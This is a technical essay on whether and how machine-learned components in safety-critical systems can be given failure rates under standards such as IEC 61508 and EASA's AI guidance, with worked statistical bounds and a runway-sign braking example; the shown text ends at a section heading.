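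Railway signalling has its own standards, EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) names EN 50129 as the railway adaptation of the general approach. Signalling engineers calculate whether random hardware failures stay within the tolerable hazard rate. They guard against systematic failures by applying the measures that the standards prescribe for the safety integrity level (SIL).

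Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. The level determines which objectives the developers must meet. At level A, for instance, their tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. DO-178C states that a level does not imply a failure rate, so engineers cannot enter a rate for software in a safety assessment as they would for hardware.

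### The case against a number

A failure budget can make a known fault acceptable. The tank's classifier missed two known kinds of dangerous pressure rise but stayed within its budget, so the owner could leave both faults in place. Under the traditional approach, a known dangerous fault is a reason to change the software, however rare the condition that triggers it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, argues that treating software failures as random is technically infeasible and does not help to uncover the design faults behind them. One of her examples is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access the same data at the same time, and an engineer could know how often this happens without knowing why.

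People may also use a software failure rate in formulas that work only for random failures. Klüver and colleagues explain that a second, identical channel protects a system from random hardware faults but not from a systematic fault, which will probably affect both channels under the same conditions. Suppose the tank's designers install two copies of the classifier and multiply 0.003 by 0.003 to get nine in a million. If both copies receive the same signal, they miss the same rises, so the true figure is still 0.003.

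A classifier's failure rate can also be less precise than it looks. A failure rate for a valve usually comes from records of many similar valves in many plants. The classifier's figure comes from a test that someone assumed to be representative, and at SIL 4 it may depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of a distribution, as in the left-right example. Once both figures are in the same column of a fault tree, nothing shows that the evidence for the classifier's figure is so much weaker.

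These are good reasons to distrust a particular number, but leaving the row blank has the same effect as entering zero. Without the classifier's share, the tank's total falls from 0.0099 to 0.0069, although the classifier misses as many rises as before. Engineers accept zero by convention for conventional software because they believe a rigorous process has removed nearly all the faults that matter. Zero is the least defensible number for a classifier, because its designers know it makes mistakes and often have a rough estimate of how many from testing.

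The objection therefore depends on whether rigour can make a learned component's errors negligible, and at present it mostly can't. According to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, safety arguments have traditionally relied on proof that a system behaves deterministically and that this behaviour is safe throughout. The guide finds a gap between the methods that produce AI algorithms and those that the standards recommend. The level A tests in DO-178C illustrate this gap. The code that runs a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions, so it can pass the tests easily, but the tests barely examine the learned weights, which determine the behaviour that matters.

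An engineer who rejects failure rates for learned software can therefore be consistent only by keeping it out of any function that needs a safety integrity level (SIL). This position is respectable and close to what railways do now.

### Khlaaf on failures that nobody has seen before

Khlaaf thinks that neither approach works for learned systems. To set a tolerable risk, engineers need to know what can go wrong and how often. They know this for control and instrumentation systems, but she argues that the scale and stochastic nature of learned models lead to novel failures that nobody can quantify in the same way. Rigour fails because formal methods assume that developers determine a system's behaviour through its design, whereas the design of a learned model determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn".

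The argument about quantification is strongest for the systems Khlaaf mainly has in mind, general-purpose models such as GPT-3. People use these for tasks that no one listed in advance, so there is no operating profile over which to add up the failures. The argument is weaker for a component with one narrow task. A detector that looks for people on a railway track can fail dangerously in an endless variety of circumstances, but every such failure is a missed person. Testers can count misses without knowing their causes, but only in conditions that they thought to include in the test. To that extent, Khlaaf is right about narrow components as well.

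Calling the failures stochastic doesn't support her argument against failure rates, because if a frozen classifier's answers did vary at random, that would be a reason to estimate a rate.

Khlaaf's own remedy removes part of the difficulty. She wants assessors to begin with an operational design domain, a description of the conditions a system is designed for, because a vehicle that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets. Once engineers have fixed the domain, they can begin to estimate how common each condition is. Her risk assessments also need a likelihood for each hazard. In one illustration, she rates biased output from a language model as "occasional", a band between one in 1,000 and one in ten. She does not say how to establish such a figure.

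### What "not recommended" covers

In a table of software techniques, IEC 61508-3 lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. The next entry, dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault, has the same rating. The rating is a strong warning, but developers may still use the technique if they justify it and the assessor agrees.

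Braband and Schäbe read the entry narrowly. Part 7 of the standard describes AI as an aid to fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision. From this they infer that the warning concerns a control system that responds unpredictably to its own faults. On their reading, the warning would not apply to a learned component that performs the control function itself, which they call "a feature".

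This reading of the text is convincing, because the entry names fault correction and little else. But it doesn't follow that the standard permits learned control functions. The committee that wrote the entry was probably not thinking of them, and unpredictability, the reason Braband and Schäbe give for the warning, applies to a learned controller too. They try to answer this objection by redefining predictability. In their view, a system is predictable if its systematic failures are negligible and its random failures are rare enough, so an AI system need only be statistically predictable.

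That step matters because it moves the model's wrong answers from the systematic category, where the standard requires rigour, to the random category, where it requires a low rate. Critics can reasonably reply that only the classification of the answers has changed. The reclassification would do little harm if developers still had to meet every requirement for systematic faults that makes sense for a learned model. Braband and Schäbe ask for something like this when they say that the assessor must see the model and check it against established theory.

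### TR 5469 and Ladkin's critique

In 2024 the international bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI in safety functions, TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged. It contains guidance and no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

| Class | Can developers show that it is safe? |
| --- | --- |
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards |
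| II | Only partly with existing standards, but additional methods can fill the gap |
| III | No, because no adequate set of methods is known |

A single system can contain components of more than one class. The software libraries beneath a neural network can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. A model with learned parameters can still be class I if engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards. The class describes how well engineers can examine a component, so a class I component may still fail often. Braband and Schäbe's left-right classifier would probably be class I, since it has only one threshold to inspect, but it would still miss some left objects because the two populations overlap.

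TR 5469 also divides an AI system into a model and its parameters. The model is the general machinery, such as the structure of a neural network. Training produces the parameters, which contain most of the system's knowledge of the task. Engineers can often check the model's implementation by conventional means, but a neural network's parameters are usually too complex to understand and verify.

This division does not match the one between model-level error and training-sample error. A programmer can implement straight-line regression perfectly, and an assessor can confirm it by ordinary methods, but the line will still be wrong for Anscombe's curved data. Both the choice of model and the sample affect the parameters. An engineer who followed the report's division and assigned the whole failure allowance to the parameters could not tell from that allowance whether to collect more data or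 change the model.

Ladkin, a safety specialist at the German firm Causalis, criticizes an earlier form of the division in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024). The wording he quotes, which seems to come from a draft, describes an AI system as a combination of an algorithm and a model. The model contains the knowledge, and the algorithm queries it, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle. He thinks the description suits some theorem-proving programs, but not adaptive control.

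His main example is the NF-15B, a modified fighter aircraft that NASA used for flight experiments in the early 2000s. A neural network helped the pilot keep control after the loss of some control surfaces. The controller in such a system outputs commands to the aircraft and sends no queries. The draft compared the algorithm to a software library and gave it no safety role of its own. But wrong commands from an adaptive controller can directly cause an accident.

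The published wording resolves part of Ladkin's objection. A neural controller has a structure and weights like any other network, so it fits the division into model and parameters reasonably well. But the report's classification table allows only offline learning for AI that is part of a safety function or can affect one. The NF-15B's network kept learning in flight, so Ladkin is still right that the guidance leaves out this type of controller.

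Ladkin offers little in place of a failure rate. He would require an adaptive controller to be accurate on all inputs within its operating envelope, which, read literally, allows no errors. For other models, he would have engineers find out which queries arise and argue that the model answers them accurately. He calls translating this into risk "the big question" and does not attempt it. He considers statistical evaluation possible in theory but controversial for safety-related software.

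He also cites research on networks whose decisions depend on the order of the training data. For such a network, the training set alone does not determine the error, and the error rate of one trained version is weak evidence of the next version's.

TR 5469 is more open to statistics than Ladkin is. It acknowledges that a deterministic model can appear probabilistic in a complex environment. Engineers already make statistical assumptions about random hardware failures and about software with a long service record, and TR 5469 describes extending those assumptions to that environment as "relatively novel". The extension is close to what Braband and Schäbe proposed.

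### The successors in late 2026

The third edition of IEC 61508, which will replace the 2010 edition, is almost finished. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, but the new edition is still in development, according to IEC's catalogue entry for Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027.

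The new edition adopts the three classes from TR 5469 under the name "software technology classes". BSI, the British standards body, published a draft scope of Part 1 for comment. Under that draft, the standard applies to class I, and to class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft scope does not list class III. However, a note allows engineers to apply the SIL concept to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class. The computer could therefore have a SIL, which limits its random failures, without any limit on the learned algorithm's wrong answers.

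The rest of the revision still relies on rigorous development for software rather than failure rates. IEC's summary of Part 3 lists a clearer distinction between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability its software achieves. The summary of Part 6 includes new guidance on estimating failure rates from field records, with confidence intervals. None of these summaries mentions a failure rate for learned software.

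TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469 and turns guidance into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, lists terminology, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures for use alongside existing safety standards, but does not list failure rates. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* records the latest step for Part 3, a collection of examples, as the close of comments on a committee draft on 11 April 2026. If the series is not ready when the new IEC 61508 appears, developers of class II components will have a standard that depends on an unfinished document.

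Manufacturers need an answer soon because, from 20 January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation will require independent assessors to examine safety components that use machine learning (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026). That paper, *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, finds that the assessors have not yet accepted any concrete, systematic approach. Klüver and colleagues describe one proposal, an "AI-SIL", which sets the level of rigour based on the SIL of the function, the complexity of the component's inputs and the unpredictability of its outputs.

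Locherer and colleagues prefer an assurance argument, which breaks the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. This avoids a single failure rate but still requires numbers, because they want each safety requirement turned into a measurable property of the model. For a person detector, they suggest an alert when it misses a person in more than a set number of successive frames, such as five, but someone still has to decide how often such a run of misses is acceptable.

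### Failure-free hours

Conventional software already has a statistical route to approval, known as "proven in use", in which the developers show that a program has run long enough without a dangerous failure. Braband and Schäbe consider this route for AI and quote a minimum of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4.

The two figures cannot both be right. The limits on dangerous failures per hour fall by a factor of ten at each level, so SIL 1 and SIL 4 should differ by a factor of 1,000, whereas these figures differ by only 100. The formula for a test without failures gives the correct sequence. At 95% confidence, the required time is about three divided by the permitted hourly rate:

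| SIL | Upper limit, failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 7 months |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 6 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 60 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 600 years |

The figure for SIL 4 is correct, but 3 million hours is the requirement for SIL 2. It would also fit the strict end of SIL 1, but the strict end of SIL 4 would then need 3 billion hours. The mistake matters because Braband and Schäbe conclude that the required hours are hard to collect and that assessors must analyse the model instead. This is plainly true for SIL 3 and SIL 4, but a medium-sized fleet could collect the hours for SIL 1 in its first year.

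Hours are a poor measure for a detector, though. Suppose the 100 trains run for 300,000 hours and meet only 30 obstacles, all of which the detector finds. The record supports a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour on those lines. But it is weak evidence about the detector itself, because 30 successes show only that the detector probably misses fewer than one obstacle in ten. On a line with ten times as many obstacles, the hourly failure rate could be ten times higher. Some misses will also go unnoticed. If a train pushes aside a branch that the detector missed, there may be no record of the failure unless somebody reviews the video.

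This route weakens the claim that software cannot have a failure rate, because failure-free hours are evidence of reliability only if dangerous failures occur with some frequency that the hours can bound. The third edition of IEC 61508 will keep the route, and IEC's summary of Part 7 lists new wording, explanations and examples for it.

### Pai's question

In an August 2023 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Ganesh Pai described a dispute in a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, which was drafting guidance on machine learning in aircraft. Members disagreed about whether a learned model has failure modes and failure rates, taking the same two positions as in the old debate about software. Pai noted that the European aviation regulator, EASA, accepted both concepts for learned models in its guidance, which he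 thought contradicted its position that software has neither.

It is contradictory to say that a trained model can have a failure probability but conventional software cannot. Both are software, and a conventional program that mishandles certain inputs also fails as often as those inputs occur. A regulator can still defend treating them differently on practical grounds. Developers of conventional software can use a specification to find and correct faults, and they aim to leave none that matter. Developers of a learned model have examples instead of a specification, and they expect the model to keep making some errors.

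How often a component fails also affects whether its failure rate can be measured. A test of a few thousand cases can measure the failure rate of a model that misses one object in 1,000, but no feasible test can measure a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the order of magnitude that aviation requires for catastrophic failures. A failure rate is therefore easiest to justify for a component that fails fairly often. For a learned component with a SIL 4 budget, the evidence for a failure rate would be as poor as it is for conventional software.

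## European aviation guidance and bounds on error from training data

A developer can estimate a learned component's failure rate by testing the finished model. Another method is to measure the model's error on its training data, add a proven upper bound on the generalisation gap, and compare the sum with the failure budget. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for such a bound in its guidance on machine learning.

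Budgeting separately for the risk from limited training data helps engineers see which figure to reduce. If the tank's classifier has a training error of 0.001 and a bound of 0.002, it just meets its allowance of 0.003. Engineers can reduce a large training error with a better model, or a large bound with more data or a simpler model. For most modern neural networks, however, the bound is far larger than any budget.

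### Carrying a bound through to a hazard rate

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using such bounds in the safety case of a whole system. A typical bound has the following form. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $h$ in a family $H$ satisfies

$$\text{Error}_{\text{true}}(h) \le \text{Error}_{\text{emp}}(h) + f(H, D, \delta)$$

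Here $D$ is the training data, $\text{Error}_{\text{emp}}$ is the error measured on it, and $f$ is a margin that depends on how complex the family is. $\delta$ is the chance that the data were so unrepresentative that the inequality fails.

The engineers train a model, measure its error and compute the bound. If the bound is too high, they add data and repeat the process. Once it is low enough, they enter it in the hazard analysis and compare the resulting hazard rate with the tolerable one. Kaindl and Kramer would also include failures of the computer that runs the model. They give no worked example. For the tank, if a dangerous rise occurs every five years and the failure probability is 0.003, one rise is missed in about 1,700 years, or roughly $7\times10^{-8}$ per hour.

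The paper is presented as a vision and leaves open how to treat $\delta$. Braband and Schäbe counted their lack of confidence against the budget, and by that method a shortfall in confidence of 0.001 would use up a third of the classifier's 0.003. The loop makes this worse because each round produces a new bound that may be wrong. After ten rounds, the chance that at least one was wrong could be 0.01. However, reducing the shortfall takes little extra data, as the next calculation shows.

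### A fixed model and a model chosen from the data

The simplest bound of this kind is Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It applies to a model $f$ that the engineers fixed before they saw the data. Suppose they run it on $n$ independent cases from the operating profile and measure an error rate $\hat R(f)$. The chance that this differs from the true rate $R(f)$ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is limited by

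$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(f)-R(f)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To keep that chance below $\delta$, they need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With a tolerance of 0.01 and a shortfall of 0.001, this gives about 38,000 fresh test cases. Reducing the shortfall a thousandfold, to one in a million, raises the number only to about 73,000. Reducing the tolerance raises it much more. A tolerance of 0.001 on missed rises, which might be useful for the tank's classifier, requires 3.8 million dangerous rises.

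Hoeffding's inequality requires more test cases than necessary for good models because it has to hold for any error rate, including rates near one half, where test results vary most. For a model that passes every test, the simpler formula for flawless runs requires only about 690 cases to show an error below 0.01 with the same shortfall in confidence.

The inequality fails if the engineers apply it to the training data, because they chose the model for doing well on exactly those cases. Among many candidates, some will look good by luck, and training tends to pick them. The standard remedy is the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances. If the family contains $M$ models, then

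$$\Pr\big(\text{some } f \text{ is off by more than } \varepsilon\big)\le 2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

This covers whichever model the training procedure picks. The number of cases required now depends on the logarithm of the number of models, which adds little for a small family of models but makes the requirement impractically large for a neural network. A network with one million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can take $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ different forms, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million.

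| What the engineers want to bound | Kind of data | Cases needed for ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One finished model | Fresh test data | 38,000 |
| The tank's alarm rule, chosen from five possible thresholds | Training data | 46,000 |
| The best of ten finished models | Fresh test data | 49,500 |
| A network with one million 32-bit parameters | Training data | 110 billion |

The last figure is about 111,000 training cases per parameter. If the network makes no errors on its training data, a sharper version of the argument shows that 2.2 billion cases are enough, which is still more than can be collected for almost any safety function.

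Because the union bound holds for the whole family of models, it limits the training-sample error. If every model's measured error is within $\varepsilon$ of its true error, and training picks the model with the lowest measured error, then that model's true error is at most $2\varepsilon$ above the lowest in the family. A test of the finished model measures only the total error, so engineers cannot tell from it how much more data would have helped.

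### PAC-Bayes and compression

The union bound treats every setting of the parameters as equally likely to come out of training, which is very pessimistic. An older alternative measures a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way. This doesn't help much here, because even if the million-parameter network's VC dimension were only equal to its number of parameters, EASA's example VC formula would require about 120 billion training cases for the same tolerance. The VC dimension of a deep network can be higher than its number of parameters.

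PAC-Bayes bounds (the first part stands for "probably approximately correct") charge only for how much the training data changed the model. Before seeing the data, the engineers choose a prior $\pi$, a probability distribution over models. Training produces another distribution, $\rho$, concentrated on models that fit the data. In a well-known version by the computer scientist David McAllester, the gap between average true error and average training error is at most

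$$\sqrt{\frac{KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta+\frac52\ln n+8}{2n-1}}$$

$KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training moved the distribution. It is small if training ended where the prior already put most of its weight, however many parameters the network has.

The requirement is still severe. With a million training cases, a tolerance of 0.01 and a shortfall of 0.001, the divergence can be at most about 150, or about 217 bits. The prior would have to be so good that training adds no more information than seven 32-bit parameters can hold. The bound also poses a problem for a safety case, because it applies to the average error of models drawn at random from $\rho$, while an aircraft normally carries one fixed model.

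Compression bounds work because many trained networks are highly redundant. If engineers can replace a network with a much simpler one that gives nearly the same answers, they need to count only the simpler networks. The guarantee then covers the compressed network, so they should install that one.

In 2020, Kaindl and Kramer reported that the best compression bound was still orders of magnitude above the measured error, though it ranked models in roughly the right order. They suggested that such bounds could already help engineers choose between models. By 2024, researchers had proved non-trivial bounds for some large image classifiers and even language models. This was a scientific advance, but the bounds were typically tens of per cent, which is too high to be useful for a budget of three in a thousand.

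### What EASA asks applicants to show

The second issue of EASA's Concept Paper on AI, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. Aviation does not normally assign software a failure rate, but EASA asks applicants to identify a learned component's failure modes and, where the safety assessment is quantitative, to estimate the probability of each conservatively.

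Two of its numbered objectives concern generalisation. One requires the applicant to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", and a later one requires them to verify those bounds on the test data. The results go into the safety assessment as margins on the performance that the model has to achieve. EASA describes a possible sequence of steps:

1. Define the model's inputs and outputs and list its failure modes.
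2. Choose performance measures that reflect the hazard, and work out how they translate into failure probabilities.
3. Compute a generalisation bound, and add a margin to the performance requirement.
4. Work out how the processing after the model changes the failure probability, usually for the better.
5. Study the conditions in which errors are unusually frequent, and restrict or redesign the system accordingly.

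If the margin is unacceptably large, EASA suggests constraining the training more tightly or changing the system architecture. It also warns that the resulting errors are averages over all inputs. A landing aid with an average error of 0.001 might fail mostly in low sun, so a pilot who lands in low sun every evening would face a much higher risk.

The third step can lead to the same double counting as with the tank's classifier, because EASA asks for both the model's final performance on the test data and a margin derived from the generalisation gap. That margin applies to the training error. A test result needs only a margin, usually much smaller, to account for the finite number of tests.

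EASA's two categories of uncertainty nearly match the split between model-level error and training-sample error, but not exactly. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when the training data do not cover the operating conditions, and is the only kind that more data can reduce. Applicants must account for aleatory uncertainty in any quantitative assessment, while a set of development objectives addresses epistemic uncertainty. The error from a model family that is too simple, like a straight line fitted to curved data, does not clearly fit either category. EASA covers it under a separate objective, which requires applicants to balance a model family's bias against its variance, meaning how much the trained model depends on the particular training sample. One recommended method is to retrain the model on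 resampled data. This is probably the most practical way to see the effect of the training sample, though it cannot reveal conditions that are missing from the data.

EASA will not initially accept learned components at the two strictest assurance levels, A and B, or components that keep learning in service. It also acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation.

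### The rules and the industry standard in late 2026

The Concept Paper is guidance, although EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA is also preparing binding rules. On 10 November 2025, it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act and as a framework that other aviation domains could adopt later. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal was to follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to each domain's regulations. When EASA (2026) summarised its recent work for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, it listed only the first proposal.

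On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human supervision. Comments closed on 12 August. EASA (2026) called this issue the last Concept Paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for learned components, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. Pai saw members of the committee writing it disagree about failure rates. The standard was still in preparation when EASA published its guidance in March 2024, and the agency's September 2026 summary does not mention it. Applicants therefore have objectives without an agreed way to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) likewise notes that no regulatory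 guidelines cover the tools and methods for EASA's objectives.

### Bounds computed on real models

EASA had reason to doubt its requirement before publishing it. In 2020 it studied design assurance for neural networks with Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing a camera-based landing aid. According to EASA, the study found that the bounds for large models are often "too large without an unreasonable amount of training data".

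The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) later quantified this. It reports a two-year project in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to meet EASA's objectives. They began by training six networks, ranging from about 570,000 to 22 million parameters, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of clothing in ten classes.

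The researchers measured error by cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. Giving each of the ten classes the same probability produces a loss of 2.3 without any learning, so a guarantee is useful only if it is well below that. The actual gap between training and test loss was at most 0.4. The smallest bound for any trained network was 1.2, and many were above 10. Before training, when the researchers had to make cautious assumptions about the parameters, one bound reached 62,218.

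The MLEAP Consortium then redesigned one network to make the bounds smaller, reducing it to about 425,000 parameters. (The report says that the original had 8.3 million, but the bounds it lists for the original match those of a network with 1.5 million.) One bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8 and another from 1.62 to 0.54, but the test loss rose from 0.23 to 0.29 and accuracy fell from 91% to 89%. In a failure budget, this trade makes sense only if the margin shrinks by more than the error grows and the total then fits the budget. Even under the improved guarantee, the network could give the correct class an average probability of just 37%.

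On three aviation systems, the results depended almost entirely on size:

| System | Parameters | Smallest bound after training | Largest bound after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| Detection of dents in aircraft skin | 7 million | 15 | 4,642 |
| Transcription of air traffic control speech | 310 million | 7 | 16,425 |

The bounds for the two large systems are too loose to be useful. The MLEAP Consortium estimates that tight bounds would need more than a billion training examples. The small collision-avoidance network has a useful bound because it has few parameters and a huge amount of data.

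That success is modest, because the network's task is to reproduce a lookup table of the cost of each possible manoeuvre, and engineers can compare the network with the table entry by entry. The bound also limits the average error in the costs, not the probability of a wrong command. The MLEAP Consortium points out that the costs of two manoeuvres may differ by only 1%, in which case a tiny error in each can change the command. Before the bound could enter a failure budget, somebody would have to convert it into a probability of wrong commands, and then of dangerous ones.

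The large systems also expose a weakness in EASA's second objective, verifying the bound on test data. Looser bounds are easier to verify, and a bound of 4,642 passes this check because no measured gap will exceed it.

The bounds also did not reliably help with choosing a model. Among the fully connected networks, choosing by the bounds would have meant using the one with the fewest layers, but tuning led to a deeper one. The researchers also warn that some complexity measures correlate negatively with how well models generalise, which undermines the more modest use that Kaindl and Kramer had in mind.

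For the time being, EASA offers an alternative: bounds from a large separate test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity. The MLEAP Consortium considered a bound of this type and rejected it as useless, on the grounds that the set of possible models is infinite. This seems mistaken, because the set of models has to be independent of the test data but may depend on the training data, so it can consist of just the six trained networks. With 10,000 test images, the bound shows with 95% confidence that none of the six has a true misclassification rate more than 1.6 percentage points above its measured one, provided that nobody used those images to design the networks. That margin is too wide for most safety functions, but the guarantee is valid and requires 10,000 labelled images instead of a billion.

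For a large network, bounding error with a test set is better in nearly every respect than bounding it from the training data. It needs less data, gives a tighter limit, and applies to the model used in flight. Training-data bounds would become attractive if they improved enough that developers no longer needed a large test set, which matters when dangerous cases are rare and expensive to label.

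### The same-distribution assumption

Every bound described here, whether it uses training data or test data, assumes that the cases are independent draws from the distribution the component will meet in use. This independence is easily lost, for example when the cases are video frames. A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 38,000 images in 21 minutes, but if they all show one approach to one runway, they are closer to one independent case than to 38,000.

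The pressure tank's test rig, where slow rises were too rare, shows that a bound can fail in operation when the training data come from the wrong distribution. The rule that training picks there has an error of 6.5% on the rig. With 10,000 recordings, five possible thresholds and a shortfall of 0.001, the union bound adds 2.1 percentage points, so the engineers can prove that the error is at most about 8.6%. The same rule has an error of 11% in the plant, which doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof covers only the rig. Ten times as many recordings from the rig would tighten the bound, but it still wouldn't apply to the plant.

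The MLEAP Consortium saw a similar effect when it enlarged the Fashion-MNIST training set with rotated and shifted copies of its images. The test loss fell until the set contained about 100,000 images, 40,000 of them altered, and then rose as altered images came to make up most of the set. The researchers attribute the rise to the training set no longer resembling the test set. A formula based only on the number of images would have predicted steady improvement up to a million. The same thing could happen in Kaindl and Kramer's loop, where engineers keep adding unusual cases until the bound is good enough. Kaindl and Kramer recognise that this may break the assumption, but say only that engineers must take care to preserve it.

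EASA wants applicants to define the operating conditions precisely, show that their data cover them, and monitor the inputs in service. One technique from the Daedalean study is a discriminator, a second program that should accept inputs like those in the training data and reject others. It can catch kinds of input that are absent from the training data. It would not have caught the tank problem, because every grade of pressure rise had occurred on the rig, only in different proportions.

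Engineers need records from real operation to detect a change in proportions, and EASA requires applicants to plan for such records. Before entry into service, engineers have to rely on what they know about the environment. The MLEAP Consortium tested a range of tools for assessing representativeness and found none that measures it directly, because that would require knowing the true distribution.

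## An aircraft braking aid that reads runway signs

EASA wants applicants to connect a model's performance measures to the safety assessment, but it does not specify how to convert an allowed probability of a harmful event into an allowed error rate for a neural network. Pai works through this conversion for a system that warns pilots before they taxi past a No Entry sign. The system comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). Pai rearranges the system, corrects its fault tree and replaces its probability model.

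*AI Safety* (2025), a paper for a helicopter conference, also tries to link the performance measures of a two-class classifier to its failure modes. Pai's method has informed the committee writing the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

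### Twelve images in just over a second

A forward-facing video camera on the aircraft films the taxiway. Software prepares the images, and a deep convolutional neural network looks for a No Entry sign in each one. A final step confirms a sign if a window of 12 images contains enough detections, in any order. The braking controller then sends an alert to the crew. It can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out.

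The learned component consists of the network together with the preparation and counting steps. Dmitriev and colleagues assigned counting to the braking controller and called it tracking. Moving it into the learned component lets one failure budget cover the whole task of finding a sign, and lets engineers compensate for a weaker network with a more lenient counting rule.

The time available for detection determines the length of the window. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to detect a sign from no more than 85 metres away. The pilot takes three seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 46 metres, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 metres. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection, so a window of 12 images corresponds to roughly ten images per second.

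The pilot is still the main protection. The crew should see the sign and slow down without help, so the analysis classes a failure of the alert as minor. Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* describes three versions of a runway sign reader with rising development assurance levels: D for one that only announces signs, C for one that can also make an emergency stop, and A or B for one used in autonomous aircraft.

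*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) used two redundant networks of different design for level C. Pai's system has a single channel, so the failure of any element disables the alert. He considers this the most demanding arrangement for the network, since redundancy would allow each network a looser limit. Redundancy allows this only if the two networks tend to miss different signs.

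### From 0.001 per flight hour to 0.0002 per sign

The quantitative safety objective for a malfunction of the alert is 0.001 per flight hour, or 0.004 over the four-hour flight that the analysis assumes. The analysis allots a tenth of this, 0.0004 per flight, to missed signs. An average flight encounters two No Entry signs, so the budget is 0.0002 per sign.

The 0.0002 makes most sense as a limit per sign, although Pai describes it as a limit per flight or per taxi operation. It comes from dividing a limit per flight by the number of signs, and the probability model that follows deals with one sign at a time.

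Pai corrects how the 2024 fault tree classifies missed signs. The 2024 analysis had two failure conditions, loss of the alert and malfunction of the alert. It counted missed signs as loss and only false alerts as malfunction. Pai points out that the system can miss a sign while every part of it is switched on and available, so he counts both false and missing alerts as malfunctions. The correction changes none of the numbers, because both conditions are minor and have the same limit of 0.001 per flight hour, and he keeps the 2024 budget. It would matter in a system where false and missing alerts had effects of different severity.

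The tree follows recommended aviation practice by leaving out logic errors in the conventional software of the braking controller and the warning system, but it includes the learned component's wrong answers. Pai acknowledges that including them departs from convention and justifies it with his definition of a model's failure probability.

The tree includes false alerts, but the analysis allocates none of the budget to them. The component's 0.0002 is supposed to cover both missed signs and false alerts, but the analysis considers only scenes that contain a sign and allocates the full amount to missed signs. During most taxiing no such sign is in view, and the only possible malfunction is a false alert. Pai concedes that his requirements are too optimistic until he accounts for false alerts.

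He also assumes that the camera works, that the data arrive uncorrupted and in order, and that nothing in the scene resembles a No Entry sign. The last assumption is doubtful at an airport, where many signs are red with white markings.

### Six detections out of twelve

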